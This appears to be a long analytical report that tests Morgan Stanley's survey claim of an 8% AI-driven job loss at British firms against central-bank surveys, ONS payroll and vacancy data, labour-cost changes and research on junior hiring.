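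Official figures show that retail lost far less than 8% of its jobs. The British Retail Consortium's *Retail employment falls as costs rise* (2026) puts retail jobs at an average of 2.79 million over the four quarters to March 2026, which was 66,000, or 2.3%, fewer than a year earlier. An 8% loss would have been about 228,000 jobs. Rachel Fletcher's figure for European firms outside cars and transport was a little lower, at 6% to 7%, but even a 6% loss would have been about 171,000 jobs.

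Shops were also losing jobs long before ChatGPT. Retail employment has fallen by 398,000 in ten years, or about 40,000 a year, so only about 26,000 of the latest losses, less than 1% of retail jobs, go beyond the trend. The consortium, a trade body, blames rises in employer National Insurance and the minimum wage, which it says added £6.5 billion to the industry's costs over 14 months. It campaigns against those costs, so its explanation isn't neutral.

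The official retail category also includes clothes shops and furniture stores, which Morgan Stanley left out. Many small shops don't use AI. If established AI users employed 29% of retail workers and lost 8% of those jobs, they would account for all 66,000 jobs the industry lost. So the survey could be right about big grocers, but only if AI, or something executives called AI, caused nearly all of the industry's losses.

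Later figures for other industries show nothing close to 8% either. ONS (2026) found that in the year to October 2026 the steepest fall in payrolled employees was 2.7%, in hotels and restaurants, an industry Morgan Stanley hadn't surveyed in January. These industry totals could hide heavy losses at a minority of firms.

### Ordinary staff turnover

The British firms' separate answers on job losses and hiring are also hard to accept as effects of AI alone. On average, they attributed to AI the loss of 23% of their jobs and new hires equal to 15% of their workforce. Those numbers are large compared with overall staff turnover. ONS's *New insights on labour market dynamics from UK Linked Employer-Employee Data (LEED)* (2026) puts hires in February 2026 at 3.3% of payroll jobs and departures at 3.5%. At those monthly rates, an employer with 100 staff would have about 42 departures and 40 hires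 in a year.

Suppose this employer gave the average British answers. Of the 42 jobs people left, the firm would have eliminated or left unfilled 23 because of AI. It would have refilled the other 19, hired 15 more people because of AI, and ended the year with 92 staff.

The figures are arithmetically possible, but they would mean that AI determined what happened to more than half the jobs people left and prompted over two-fifths of the hiring, at firms such as supermarkets and hauliers. It seems more likely that executives included a good deal of ordinary turnover in their answers. The comparison is rough because turnover varies widely between industries and the ONS is still developing these statistics.

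### Jobs and productivity together

The survey's two main results can also be checked against each other. A firm's output is its number of workers multiplied by what each produces. If productivity rose by 11.5% and staff fell by 8%, output rose by about 2.6% (1.115 × 0.92 = 1.026), which is an ordinary year's growth for a British company.

The same calculation for American firms, which reported 2% more jobs, gives growth of almost 14%, or 13% with Fletcher's slightly lower figure for American productivity, 10.8%. Supermarkets, landlords and car makers don't usually grow that fast in a year, and this growth would be on top of any they would have had without AI. Multiplying averages across firms isn't exact, but the error is probably only a percentage point or two.

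One explanation is that executives were thinking of the tasks or teams that used AI, not the whole company. The bank did not define "net productivity", so that reading is possible. If an 11.5% gain applied to only a tenth of a firm's work, productivity across the whole firm would rise by about 1.2%. The table shows how that affects the implied change in output.

| | Gain applies to the whole firm | Gain applies to a tenth of its work |
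|---|---|---|
| British firms (8% fewer jobs) | +2.6% | −6.9% |
| American firms (2% more jobs) | +13.7% | +3.2% |

The narrower reading makes the American answers believable but not the British ones, because it implies that British firms' output fell by almost 7%. That is conceivable for a car maker with poor sales, but not for supermarkets in general. Neither reading makes both countries' job figures plausible. Executives probably answered each question separately, giving rough impressions that nobody asked them to reconcile.

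### The central banks' survey

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, got a very different answer from Morgan Stanley when they asked about AI's effect on jobs. The 13 researchers, many of them at central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025, a month after Morgan Stanley's interviews, to January 2026.

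They added their questions to four existing surveys, each designed to represent businesses across its country. The British one was the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's regular survey of finance chiefs and other senior managers. It gets about 2,500 responses a month from firms whose mix of industries matches the British economy. If Morgan Stanley divided its interviews evenly between countries, it covered only 187 British firms.

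Recruiters for the British panel telephone each business to confirm the executive's position, and participants are unpaid. The researchers consider this an advantage over paid online surveys, in which people sometimes pretend to be executives, and cite earlier work that put the share of impostors as high as 80%. Morgan Stanley also interviewed its executives online, so if it paid them, it would have needed good checks on who they were.

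To support the quality of the British panel, the researchers show that its employment growth has followed official payroll figures for a decade. But they first adjusted the panel's figures to have the same average and variability as the official ones, so the match shows that the panel can distinguish stronger years for job growth from weaker ones, but not that it measures the growth rate accurately.

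Each executive chose from a list of AI technologies the firm might be using, then answered how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business" over the past three years. The five possible answers were an increase of more than 5%, a smaller increase, no effect, a smaller decrease, and a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the researchers counted the larger changes as 7.5% and the smaller ones as 2.5%. They gave bigger employers more weight in every country except Australia.

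More than nine in ten firms reported no effect on employment. The table sets the results beside Morgan Stanley's.

| Country | First survey: net change in jobs over 12 months | *Firm Data on AI*: average effect on jobs over three years | *Firm Data on AI*: firms reporting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8% | −0.14% | 89% |
| Germany | −4% | +0.07% | 95% |
| Australia | −4% or −2% | +0.32% | 81% |
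| United States | +2% | −0.09% | 89% |

Britain is the only country where the two surveys agree on whether AI reduced or increased jobs. It also came last in both, though the differences in the central banks' survey are tiny. A 0.14% loss across all payrolled employees would be about 42,000 jobs over three years.

The method could understate very large losses, because a firm that halved its staff would count as having lost 7.5%, but this can't explain the gap. Since 89% of British firms reported no effect, the other 11% would each have had to lose nearly three-quarters of their staff to bring the average to 8%.

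Small losses could also be missing, since an executive who thinks AI has reduced staff by 1% may well choose "no effect". But even if every British firm that gave this answer had lost 1%, the average loss would be only about 1% over three years.

The researchers also give results for British industries, including transport and storage, which overlaps with one of Morgan Stanley's five. Firms in that industry reported that AI had reduced employment by 0.4% over three years, one of the worst results in the country. Fletcher's figure for European transport firms was 3% in one year.

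### The same gap in productivity

The two surveys differ just as much on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues defined it as the volume of sales per employee. In their survey, 89% of firms reported no effect from AI, and the average gain was 0.29% over three years. Morgan Stanley's average of 11.5% in one year is about 40 times as large.

The surveys' figures for British jobs differ by a factor of nearly 60. The gap is large for good news as well as bad, so its cause probably isn't specific to job losses.

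Many firms in the central banks' survey were probably light users of AI. The researchers found that 71% of British businesses used at least one AI technology, up from 61% in early 2025, but they counted tools for making images and drafting text. A building firm would count if its office manager wrote letters with a chatbot. The British executives in the survey used AI for an average of only 1.4 hours a week.

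The broad definition also helps explain why 71% is far above the government's estimate that one in five firms used AI or planned to. The researchers cite other British estimates of 9% for 2023, from the ONS, and 49% for 2025, from the Institute of Directors, a business group.

If Morgan Stanley's 8% applied to all these British firms using AI, they would have lost well over a million jobs, which payroll records also rule out. The figure can only be true of a much smaller group of firms that use AI more deeply than most.

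### What British firms expected next

British executives were far more pessimistic about the next three years than about the previous three. They expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.4%, the largest expected fall in the four countries. In early 2025 they had expected a fall of 0.8%. Wholesalers and retailers expected a fall of 2%, and no British industry expected a gain.

A loss of 1.4% across all payrolled employees would be about 420,000 jobs, or about 140,000 a year over three years. That is substantial, but far below 8%. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their survey can't include jobs at firms that don't exist yet, or jobs that appear because productivity gains leave people with more money to spend.

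The researchers asked some of the firms expecting job losses how those losses would happen. These firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more existing staff leaving. Only a small part of the British sample received this question, so the exact split is uncertain, but it fits the large share of unfilled posts in Morgan Stanley's results.

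Expected job losses were greater at larger firms, after allowing for industry and other differences. Morgan Stanley's results for the past year showed a similar pattern. The two surveys' findings are therefore more similar on where AI reduces jobs than on how many jobs it has eliminated.

Workers didn't share the executives' expectations. When the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 people in the United States, employees expected AI to increase staff numbers at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected a 1.2% fall. Executives know more about their companies' plans, but in McKinsey's surveys, far more of them expected AI to reduce their workforce than later reported that it had.

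### The Bank of England's update

By autumn 2026 British firms were reporting more benefit from AI but still almost no effect on employment, according to an analysis in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Heaton (2026) sets out the main findings in *Half a per cent in three years*, a company directors' guide to buying AI.

Firms in the Decision Maker Panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over three years, roughly twice what British firms had reported less than a year before. The Bank calculates this gain as 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. The firms expected AI to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three years, also more than they had forecast in the earlier survey.

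They put the effect on jobs so far at close to zero. But the Bank's agents, staff who talk to businesses around the country, heard from their contacts that AI was making firms less likely to hire people or replace those who left, though it wasn't replacing existing workers.

Both accounts can be true. A manager who decides not to create a post because of AI may compare this year's staff with last year's and report no change. The loss appears only in comparison with the number of people the firm would otherwise have employed. Some of these decisions may also be too recent or too small to show up in a survey with five broad answers.

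The ONS's payroll data fit the agents' account. The monthly hiring rate has fallen since 2022 and is 0.8 points below its level before the pandemic, while the rate at which jobs end is 0.6 points lower. If AI were pushing large numbers of people out of work, more jobs should be ending. But the jobs that end include resignations, which tend to fall when new jobs are scarce, and that fall could hide a modest rise in dismissals.

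The Bank also attributed only a small part of the pickup in output per worker since early 2024 to AI, and most of it to firms hiring fewer people. Some firms had kept spare staff when recruitment was difficult in 2022 and 2023, but no longer did. Higher employer National Insurance and minimum wages had also reduced lower-paid jobs.

This could have misled the executives who answered Morgan Stanley's survey. Over the period it covered, many would have seen AI spreading through their companies, posts staying empty and output per worker rising. They might naturally have connected the three, even if the posts stayed empty because of a tax rise.

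The Bank of England estimated that new AI activity, mostly developing and installing the technology, accounted for just under a fifth of economic growth since the start of 2026. Some of the firms doing that work will have been hiring. Morgan Stanley's January results would have missed most of those jobs, because the survey didn't cover software or professional services.

### Why the surveys differ so much

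Timing can't explain the gap. The interviews took place within about three months of each other, and the central banks' three-year period includes nearly all of Morgan Stanley's twelve months. The effects should have been larger over the longer period, unless firms cut jobs in the final year after adding them earlier.

Weighting is also an unlikely explanation. Even if Morgan Stanley counted every firm equally, weighting them by size would probably make the job loss larger, because the smallest firms reported gains.

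The choice of firms matters more, but leaving out those without AI changes little. If the 71% of British firms using AI accounted for the whole effect on jobs, their average loss would be 0.2% instead of 0.14%. How long firms have used AI and what industry they are in could make a greater difference. Even so, an 8% loss among established users in Morgan Stanley's industries would fit the 0.14% average only if they employed no more than about 2% of the workers at firms like those in the panel, or if AI had added jobs elsewhere.

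The researchers already have the data for a better test. The Decision Maker Panel began asking about AI in February 2025, so they could take firms in the same industries that were already using it then and see how their staff numbers had changed a year later. If those firms had shrunk much faster than similar firms without AI, Morgan Stanley's result would look far stronger.

Question wording probably explains much of the gap. Morgan Stanley combined separate answers on job losses and hiring, and respondents considering each in turn can easily include changes that had little to do with AI. The central banks asked for a single overall effect and offered "no effect" as an answer, an easy choice for a busy finance chief. Putting Morgan Stanley's questions to a random half of the panel would show how much the wording matters.

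Attribution remains a problem because both surveys depend on executives knowing how AI affected jobs. A finance chief may not know that a warehouse manager stopped recruiting after installing a new scheduling system. Better survey questions can't fully solve this, though the payroll data the AI Economics Institute hopes to use might help.

On present evidence, Morgan Stanley's 8% figure most likely reflects a sample of unusually committed AI users and questions that also counted ordinary staff changes. The central banks' survey is a much better guide to British business as a whole, but it doesn't show how many jobs have been lost at firms experienced in using AI in the industries Morgan Stanley covered.

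### Official totals to November 2026

Payrolled employment continued to fall slowly during 2026. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October, called the labour market "broadly flat". The table shows the annual change at several points, taken from successive ONS releases.

| Year to | Change in payrolled employees | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (early estimate) | −171,000 | −0.6% |
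| February 2026 | −74,000 | −0.2% |
| April 2026 | −138,000 | −0.5% |
| September 2026 (early estimate) | −66,000 | −0.2% |
| October 2026 (early estimate) | −95,000 | −0.3% |

Early estimates can change as more tax records arrive. ONS's *Earnings and employment from Pay As You Earn Real Time Information, UK* (2026) revised the monthly change for August from a fall of 26,000 to a rise of 1,000. Revisions of that size affect whether a month looks good or bad, but they are tiny compared with the 2.4 million jobs that an 8% loss would mean.

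The official household survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll data showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The ONS thought changes to the survey had probably exaggerated recent growth for a time, so the payroll count is the safer measure of the trend.

Unemployment was 4.6% in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Jobs Data Show Lower Unemployment and Fewer Payroll Employees* (2026), down from the 5.1% reported in the week before Bloomberg's story. The employment rate was 75.4%, up from 75.1% a year earlier, according to Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) for the Learning and Work Institute. Both rates come from the household survey, so the changes to that survey may explain part of the improvement.

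Employers were still reluctant to recruit. They had 690,000 vacancies between August and October, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic. Most of the latest decline was among smaller firms, which blamed labour and other running costs.

The October total of 30.2 million employees combines large losses in some sectors with large gains in others. Over the year, wholesale and retail lost 79,000 employees, while administrative and support services, where AI can plausibly do much of the office work, gained 52,000. That category also includes temporary employment agencies, so some of the gain may come from employers using agency workers instead of hiring permanent staff.

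## Why Britain came out worse than other countries

Net changes in jobs can differ between countries for different reasons, so the table splits Britain's gap with each of the other four countries in the first survey, using the figures in ITPro. A minus sign means British firms did worse.

| Britain compared with | Difference in net change (points) | From jobs lost | From new hires |
|---|---|---|---|
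| Japan | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Germany | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| Australia | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| United States | −10 | −6 | −4 |

Weak hiring accounts for slightly more than the whole gap between Britain and each of Japan, Germany and Australia. Job losses account for six of the ten points between Britain and the United States, but that is because American losses were unusually low. Any explanation of Britain's rank therefore has to account mainly for its weak hiring.

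### How much of the ranking could be chance

Suppose again that each country had 187 firms, about 37 in each industry, and that answers within a country had a standard deviation of 20 points. If AI had affected jobs equally in Britain and Japan, more than 60% of surveys this size would still show a gap of at least one point between them.

Even if all five countries had the same true result, one would come last by chance, and the best and worst would differ by about 3.4 points on average. The actual spread was ten points, so the countries probably do differ, but most of that spread comes from the United States. The other four were within four points of each other, and chance alone would produce a spread of about three. If Australia's loss was 2%, as in Irina Anghel's account, the spread among the four becomes six points, and chance would produce a spread that large less than one time in 20.

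Comparisons within an industry are much weaker. With 37 firms on each side, the gap between British and German supermarkets would have to be about nine points before anyone could be confident it was real.

Differences in company size between the national samples could also distort the ranking, because Morgan Stanley found a 19-point gap between the smallest firms and those with 501 to 1,000 staff. If the British sample had 39 more firms in the larger band than the German sample, and 39 fewer in the smallest, that alone would produce a four-point gap. Producing the ten-point gap with America would require a difference of 98 firms in each band, more than half the sample.

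### The second survey

In May 2026 Morgan Stanley released its second survey, which covered firms in banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Pound Sterling Live reported the results.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −8% | −6% |
| Germany | −4% | +1% |
| All countries | −4% | −5% |

Across all countries, firms in the second survey reported new hires equal to 22% of their workforce, but had eliminated or left unfilled 27% of jobs. The published results don't divide Britain's 6% net loss into jobs lost and new hires, so it isn't clear whether weak hiring was again the cause. British firms reported the largest productivity gain from AI, at 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for all countries.

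The second survey strengthens the case that British firms did worse than German ones. The gap was four points in one set of industries and seven in another. If the second survey had as many firms as the first, two gaps of that size in the same direction would hardly ever arise by chance.

The −5% average weakens the claim that Britain was the worst of all. If the bank surveyed the same five countries again and weighted them equally, then with Britain at −6% and Germany at +1%, the other three must have averaged about −6.7%, so at least one of them did worse than Britain. Rounding could just about reverse that conclusion. But the bank said Britain "remains among the most impacted", which would be an odd way to describe a country that had come last.

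Germany's move from a 4% loss to a 1% gain is the biggest surprise. Car makers may explain much of it. Rachel Fletcher said European car companies had a 13% loss in the first survey. If German car companies lost that much and each industry had equal weight, the other four German industries lost less than 2% on average. The same calculation for Britain gives a loss of nearly 7% outside the car industry, close to the 6% in the second survey. These estimates are rough because Fletcher's industry figures don't quite average out to the two countries' totals.

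Some independent research supports the German gain. Falck and Rohe (2026), economists at Germany's central bank, found that German firms' use of AI was more closely related to its ability to do the secondary parts of people's jobs than to its ability to do the core parts. They took this as a sign that AI was so far complementing work rather than replacing it. That fits a 1% gain well, but it is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which German firms said AI had eliminated 24% of their jobs before counting new hires.

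Explanations that apply to Europe as a whole now look doubtful. In February Morgan Stanley wrote that it expected the biggest negative effects in Europe, but its next survey found that German firms were adding jobs.

### Faster adoption of AI

Morgan Stanley's European strategists thought Britain's high productivity gain in the second survey was probably due to AI spreading faster there and companies focusing more on productivity. Howes reports in *Pound Sterling a Long-term AI Play* that Shreyas Gopal, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, also saw AI tools spreading particularly fast in Britain. Gopal expected this to help the pound in the long run but thought it might hurt the labour market first.

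International surveys don't show British businesses ahead in adopting AI. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), puts business adoption in mid-2025 at 34% in Britain, 37% in the European Union and 36% in the United States. The British rate had almost doubled in two years, but adoption was rising quickly elsewhere too. The rates depend on the survey question, but the IMF economists found Britain consistently close to the American and European averages.

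National adoption rates matter less here because every firm in the January survey had used AI for at least a year. British firms might still use it more heavily, or for different work. Bellon and colleagues cite the central banks' survey, in which British businesses were above average in using AI for data processing, image processing and robotics, and below average in using it to write text. Robotics could plausibly reduce hiring in a warehouse, but it is a weak explanation for the whole British result.

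Faster adoption of AI does not seem to have caused larger job losses. German and Australian firms each reported losing 24% of their jobs, slightly more than British firms did, although both countries seem to have been behind on AI. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsche Bank* (2026) reports that Germany puts less than 1% of its economic output into software, against about 4% in Sweden, and that Deutsche Bank warned in June that the country had to catch up on AI. HRD describes Australian firms as slower to adopt AI and worried about falling behind.

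Productivity gains don't predict the January ranking either. Australian firms reported the largest gains and German firms the smallest, but both had the same net job loss, according to ITPro's figures.

### An economy heavy in exposed services

In August 2026 Deutsche Bank ranked 30 economies by how much AI could disrupt them. Britain was the most exposed large economy, according to *Briten werden am stärksten unter KI leiden*, a German-language report by the news agency pressetext.

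The bank's economists looked at the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI and at how much each country's trade depends on selling exposed services, such as computing, finance and business services. *The AI bomb ticking under Israel's economic miracle*, an article on the Israeli business news site CTech, reports that Britain's exports of these services exceed its imports by about 7% of GDP, second only to Israel's 8%. Many European countries have exposed workforces, but few also rely so heavily on exporting services that AI might make cheap.

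If AI lets foreign customers produce their own financial analysis for almost nothing, British firms will earn less from selling it. But if lower prices lead customers to buy far more, a country that already has the expertise could gain. Deutsche Bank's researchers said it was impossible to know in advance which would happen.

Other rankings use different measures. The OECD ranked Britain second among countries for jobs exposed to generative AI and London first among cities, according to City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull*. Economists at the Greater London Authority (2026) cautioned in April that high exposure "does not automatically mean job losses".

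Exposure to AI can't explain the January result, though it may well matter for Britain's future. Morgan Stanley compared firms in the same five industries in each country, so it makes no difference that Britain has more bankers and consultants than Germany. The CHRO Association, a body for personnel chiefs, overlooks this when it lists Britain's many administrative and professional jobs among the possible reasons for weak hiring.

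The second survey did cover these services. If exposure were the main cause, Britain should have fallen further below the all-country average in that survey, but the gap shrank from four points to one.

### Weak demand

A firm can use a productivity gain to expand and hire when the economy is growing, but it is more likely to produce the same amount with fewer people when growth is slow. An advantage of this explanation is that it directly concerns hiring. Bloomberg's story, reprinted in Insurance Journal, listed slow growth and political instability among the pressures on British employers, and HRreview said uncertainty had made them more cautious about recruiting.

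America and Australia fit this account fairly well. America's economy grew faster than Britain's, and HRD describes Australian firms as confident about growth. Germany doesn't fit, because its firms hired five points more than British ones even though its economy was weaker. It shrank in 2023 and 2024 and barely grew in 2025, when Britain's grew by more than 1%.

Events in 2026 are also some evidence against weak demand being the main cause. The Straits Times' *AI can fix productivity. But there's a cost* (2026) reports that British growth in June was 0.3%, better than expected, and that business investment had risen by 1.7%. Vacancies still fell to 690,000 by the autumn. This evidence is limited, because employers often wait for a recovery to last before they recruit.

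### Board habits

Rebecca Hinds's criticism of British boards is more about job cuts than hiring. Her explanation could still apply, because a board can also save money by freezing recruitment, but nobody has published a comparison of boards that would test it.

HRreview describes British firms as using AI mainly to increase output with their existing staff. That describes the result fairly but doesn't explain why American managers with the same productivity gain chose to expand.

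Pressure from investors doesn't explain the difference between the countries well. German and British companies have many of the same investors, yet German firms in the second survey added jobs.

### Employer National Insurance and the minimum wage

In a single week of April 2025, British employers faced a sharp rise in the cost of low-paid staff that their foreign competitors did not. Employers pay National Insurance on the part of each worker's wage above a threshold. On 6 April the main rate rose from 13.8% to 15%, according to the payroll software company PayFit. The threshold fell from £9,100 a year to £5,000, the figure in the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2025 to 2026*. Five days earlier, the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over had risen from £11.44 an hour to £12.21.

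The table covers an adult who works 35 hours a week all year on the minimum wage. It leaves out pension contributions and any relief for small employers.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £20,821 | £22,222 | £1,401 |
| Employer National Insurance | £1,617 | £2,583 | £966 |
| Total cost | £22,438 | £24,805 | £2,367 |

The worker became 10.5% more expensive to employ. About a third of the increase came from the tax change and the rest from the higher minimum wage, including the National Insurance due on it. In *Should we pay employers to take people on?*, an essay on hiring subsidies, Evans (2026) also attributes most of the recent increase to the minimum wage.

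Better-paid staff were affected much less. Someone earning £35,000 in both years cost an extra £926 in National Insurance, or 2.4% of the total.

Evans also cites a rule of thumb used by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that a 1% rise in labour costs reduces employers' demand for labour by 0.4%. A firm with only minimum-wage staff would therefore want about 4% fewer workers, and a firm paying everyone £35,000 about 1% fewer. Supermarkets and hauliers would mostly fall between the two. The true effect was probably smaller, because part of the wage increase only kept pace with rising prices.

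An effect of 1% to 4% is large enough to explain a good part of Britain's four-point gap with Germany. The timing also fits, since Rachel Reeves announced both increases in October 2024, around the start of the twelve months Morgan Stanley asked about, and they were in force for the second half.

High labour costs would be a weaker explanation than a sudden rise in them. Bellon and colleagues note that British labour costs are above the OECD average, which gives firms more to gain from using AI to save on staff. The CHRO Association argues that employers in high-cost countries displace workers faster. But American wages are among the highest in the world, and American firms reported the fewest job losses.

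The second survey's results are mixed. Banks and software companies pay far more than supermarkets, so the April increases should have affected them less. Britain's shortfall against the all-country average was indeed smaller in those industries, but its gap with Germany was larger. A rise in the minimum wage can't explain why British banks and software companies did so much worse than German ones.

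Evans warns against blaming labour costs alone for flat employment. The survey's wording is another difficulty. It asked executives for hires due to AI, so a payroll tax should have had no direct effect on their answers if they kept strictly to the question. But if they included ordinary recruitment, as the staff turnover figures suggest, a tax that reduced hiring in general would have looked like weak hiring because of AI.

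### When labour costs and AI act together

The tax and the technology can also both cause the same job loss. For example, a firm might be able to buy a scheduling system that costs £23,500 a year and does the work of one minimum-wage employee. In 2024–25 the system would have cost about £1,100 more than the employee. A year later it would have cost about £1,300 less, so when the employee left, the firm would buy the system instead of advertising the post.

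An executive at that firm could truthfully say that AI had eliminated a job, and a trade body could just as truthfully blame the government. The firm bought the system only because its costs had risen, and it would otherwise have needed a replacement worker. Dividing such losses between AI and tax therefore makes little sense. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions about the British economy, takes a similar view of the incentives in *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?* It lists several reasons why Britain may gain more productivity from AI than other rich countries, including labour market conditions that make replacing people with machines more rewarding.

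Justin Moy, the mortgage broker who saw staff costs pushing smaller businesses towards AI, was describing this combination, though the tax change affected those businesses least. Eligible businesses can deduct £10,500 a year from their National Insurance bill, up from £5,000 before April 2025, according to a tax guide from Farrars. For a firm with five full-time adults on the minimum wage, the National Insurance bill fell from about £3,090 to £2,420, but the wage bill rose by £7,000. Its total staff costs rose by about 6%, a little over half the increase that a large employer faced for the same staff.

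The net job gain of 4% at firms with fewer than 49 employees covers all five countries, so it doesn't disprove Moy's account. If a fifth of those small firms were British and they lost 8% of their jobs, small firms elsewhere would need to have gained 7% on average to produce the 4% gain. That is possible, particularly if many of the American firms in the sample were small, so Moy could be right about Britain even though small firms gained jobs overall.

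## Whether young workers are being hit first

A firm that stops hiring mainly harms people who don't yet work there, many of whom are young. Low hiring explains most of Britain's poor result, so young people are the obvious group to look at. Morgan Stanley's surveys point to early-career workers, but published accounts of the first survey differ on how early in their careers those workers are.

Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by Insurance Journal, that British employers were most likely to cut jobs requiring two to five years' experience. But in Morgan Stanley's combined results for all the countries, people with no experience fared worst. Both accounts could be right if Britain differs from the average.

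The difference matters for policy because someone with no experience is usually a school leaver or new graduate, while someone with three years' experience may be 25 and already in work. A guaranteed apprenticeship would help the school leaver but do little for the 25-year-old.

The second survey, which used a much higher cutoff, found that jobs held by staff with less than ten years' experience were the most likely to be eliminated or left unfilled, according to Pound Sterling Live. That group includes people in their early thirties. Yet the same firms expected candidates with two to ten years' experience to be their most attractive hires over the next year, because they wanted people who could supervise AI systems or fit them into existing work.

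Complete beginners therefore seem to be worst off overall, because they face the cuts without being the favoured hires, while people with a few years' experience face more cuts but also more demand. The bank also described graduate hiring as fairly resilient at "around 40%", but it isn't clear what the 40% is a share of.

### Job advertisements

If AI is reducing demand for workers, job advertisements should have fallen furthest in the occupations most exposed to it. Bloomberg tested this with the ONS's count of online advertisements by occupation. Egan used the same source in *Generative AI*, a January 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using a 2021 measure, and took six-month averages to smooth out gaps in the data, which the ONS still calls experimental. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* compares the three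 months to May 2022 with the same period in 2025.

| Analysis | Period | Exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Since 2022 | −37% | −26% |
| Egan | Since mid-2022 | Almost −40% in the most exposed fifth | Less than half that fall in the least exposed fifth |
| McKinsey | May 2022 to May 2025 | −38% | −21% in occupations with low exposure |

The three results agree closely, though Bloomberg and Egan analysed the same data. Comparing two groups of occupations removes the effect of any slump that hits both equally. On that reasoning, a general slump explains about 55% of the fall in exposed jobs in McKinsey's figures and 70% in Bloomberg's.

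But the comparison can't remove a slump that hits office work harder than other work. Egan acknowledged that exposed occupations might simply be more sensitive to the economic cycle, and that his result was a correlation. Andrew Bailey was similarly careful. He noted that vacancies had fallen far more in exposed roles but warned against "oversimplified conclusions" about the long-term effects, according to City AM's *Is AI really to blame for Britain’s rising unemployment?*

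The starting date also exaggerates AI's apparent effect, because comparisons from mid-2022 include months of decline before ChatGPT's release that November.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, built an exposure index from the tasks that British workers do. They then compared job advertisements with the path they would have followed if trends from before ChatGPT had continued. By mid-2025, advertisements in exposed occupations were 5.5% below that path, as Egan reports. Bloomberg's figures show about 15% fewer advertisements in exposed occupations than if they had fallen in line with other occupations, and McKinsey's show over 20% fewer. Some of the difference between these estimates comes from how each group measured exposure, but much of it probably reflects trends that started before ChatGPT.

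In June 2026, Bloomberg's economists were more sceptical than its January story had been. They found that vacancies in exposed roles were falling before ChatGPT's release, fell further just after it, and had risen since the summer of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026). Tax records also showed that several vulnerable sectors had more private-sector workers than when ChatGPT came out. AI systems improved enormously after mid-2024, so if they were steadily replacing office workers, vacancies in exposed roles should have kept falling.

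### Junior posts within an occupation

A recovery in hiring for exposed occupations doesn't necessarily help beginners. British advertisements for software developers rose by 14% between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, while advertisements overall fell by about 10%, according to data from the job site Indeed reported by Fortune (2026). Much of the increase came from senior posts and posts directly linked to AI. Graduate listings were at their lowest level for the time of year since the pandemic, according to Indeed figures reported by The Decoder.

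If employers are favouring experienced workers, that would explain how vacancies could rise in occupations exposed to AI while the job market worsens for young people. AI could cause this by doing the routine coding that companies used to give to trainees. But cautious employers might also favour experience early in any recovery, because a senior developer needs less supervision.

McKinsey found no clear sign that young graduates had suffered more than older ones. Job advertisements had fallen by 33% in the occupations typical of each group. But young and older graduates do many of the same occupations, and a count by occupation does little to distinguish a trainee accountant from a finance director's deputy, so it could miss a switch from junior to senior recruitment.

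Counts of entry-level job advertisements cover junior roles directly but often lack a comparison with other jobs. The job-search site Adzuna found that advertisements for apprenticeships, internships and junior jobs without a degree requirement had fallen by almost a third since late 2022, according to Carrier Management (2025). In McKinsey's analysis, all job advertisements fell by 31% over a slightly longer period. The two sources count different things, but the similar falls give little reason to think that entry-level jobs without a degree requirement did worse than the rest.

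Official vacancy figures also show that the slump was broad. Vacancies fell by about half a million after 2022, and only a fifth of that fall came from some of the sectors most exposed to AI, including professional services, administration and IT.

### The King's College London study

The best British evidence on junior jobs comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, whose study the TUC cited to MPs. He analysed millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026) sets out the method:

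1. For each occupation, he took the share of tasks that AI could do in about half the time a person needs.
2. He averaged those scores across each firm's staff, which gave the firm an exposure score.
3. He compared highly exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after the release of ChatGPT.

The two groups of firms followed similar paths until ChatGPT came out, then gradually diverged. Highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior roles by 5.8%, according to Comment Central. Egan adds that these firms became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies.

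Klein Teeselink's study comes closer than the counts of job advertisements to testing whether beginners suffered first, because it follows individual firms and separates junior from senior staff. But its "junior" category evidently includes many people besides recent school leavers and graduates. If junior roles fell by 5.8% and accounted for almost all of a 4.5% fall in total employment, they must have made up more than three-quarters of the workforce. This calculation is rough because the estimates are averages across firms.

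Like other exposure measures, his scores don't show whether a firm had installed any AI. LinkedIn also covers office workers better than shelf-stackers, and people may take months to update their profiles.

Almost all of the effect appeared in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage industries, exposed and less exposed firms behaved much the same after ChatGPT as before. This limits the study's support for Morgan Stanley's January figure, since supermarkets and hauliers pay many of their staff modest wages. The results fit better with the second survey, which covered banking, software and professional services.

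High-wage industries such as finance and technology may also have been hurt most by higher interest rates. The similar paths before ChatGPT count against that explanation, but the data start in 2021, so they show how firms behaved before ChatGPT only during an unusual recovery from the pandemic.

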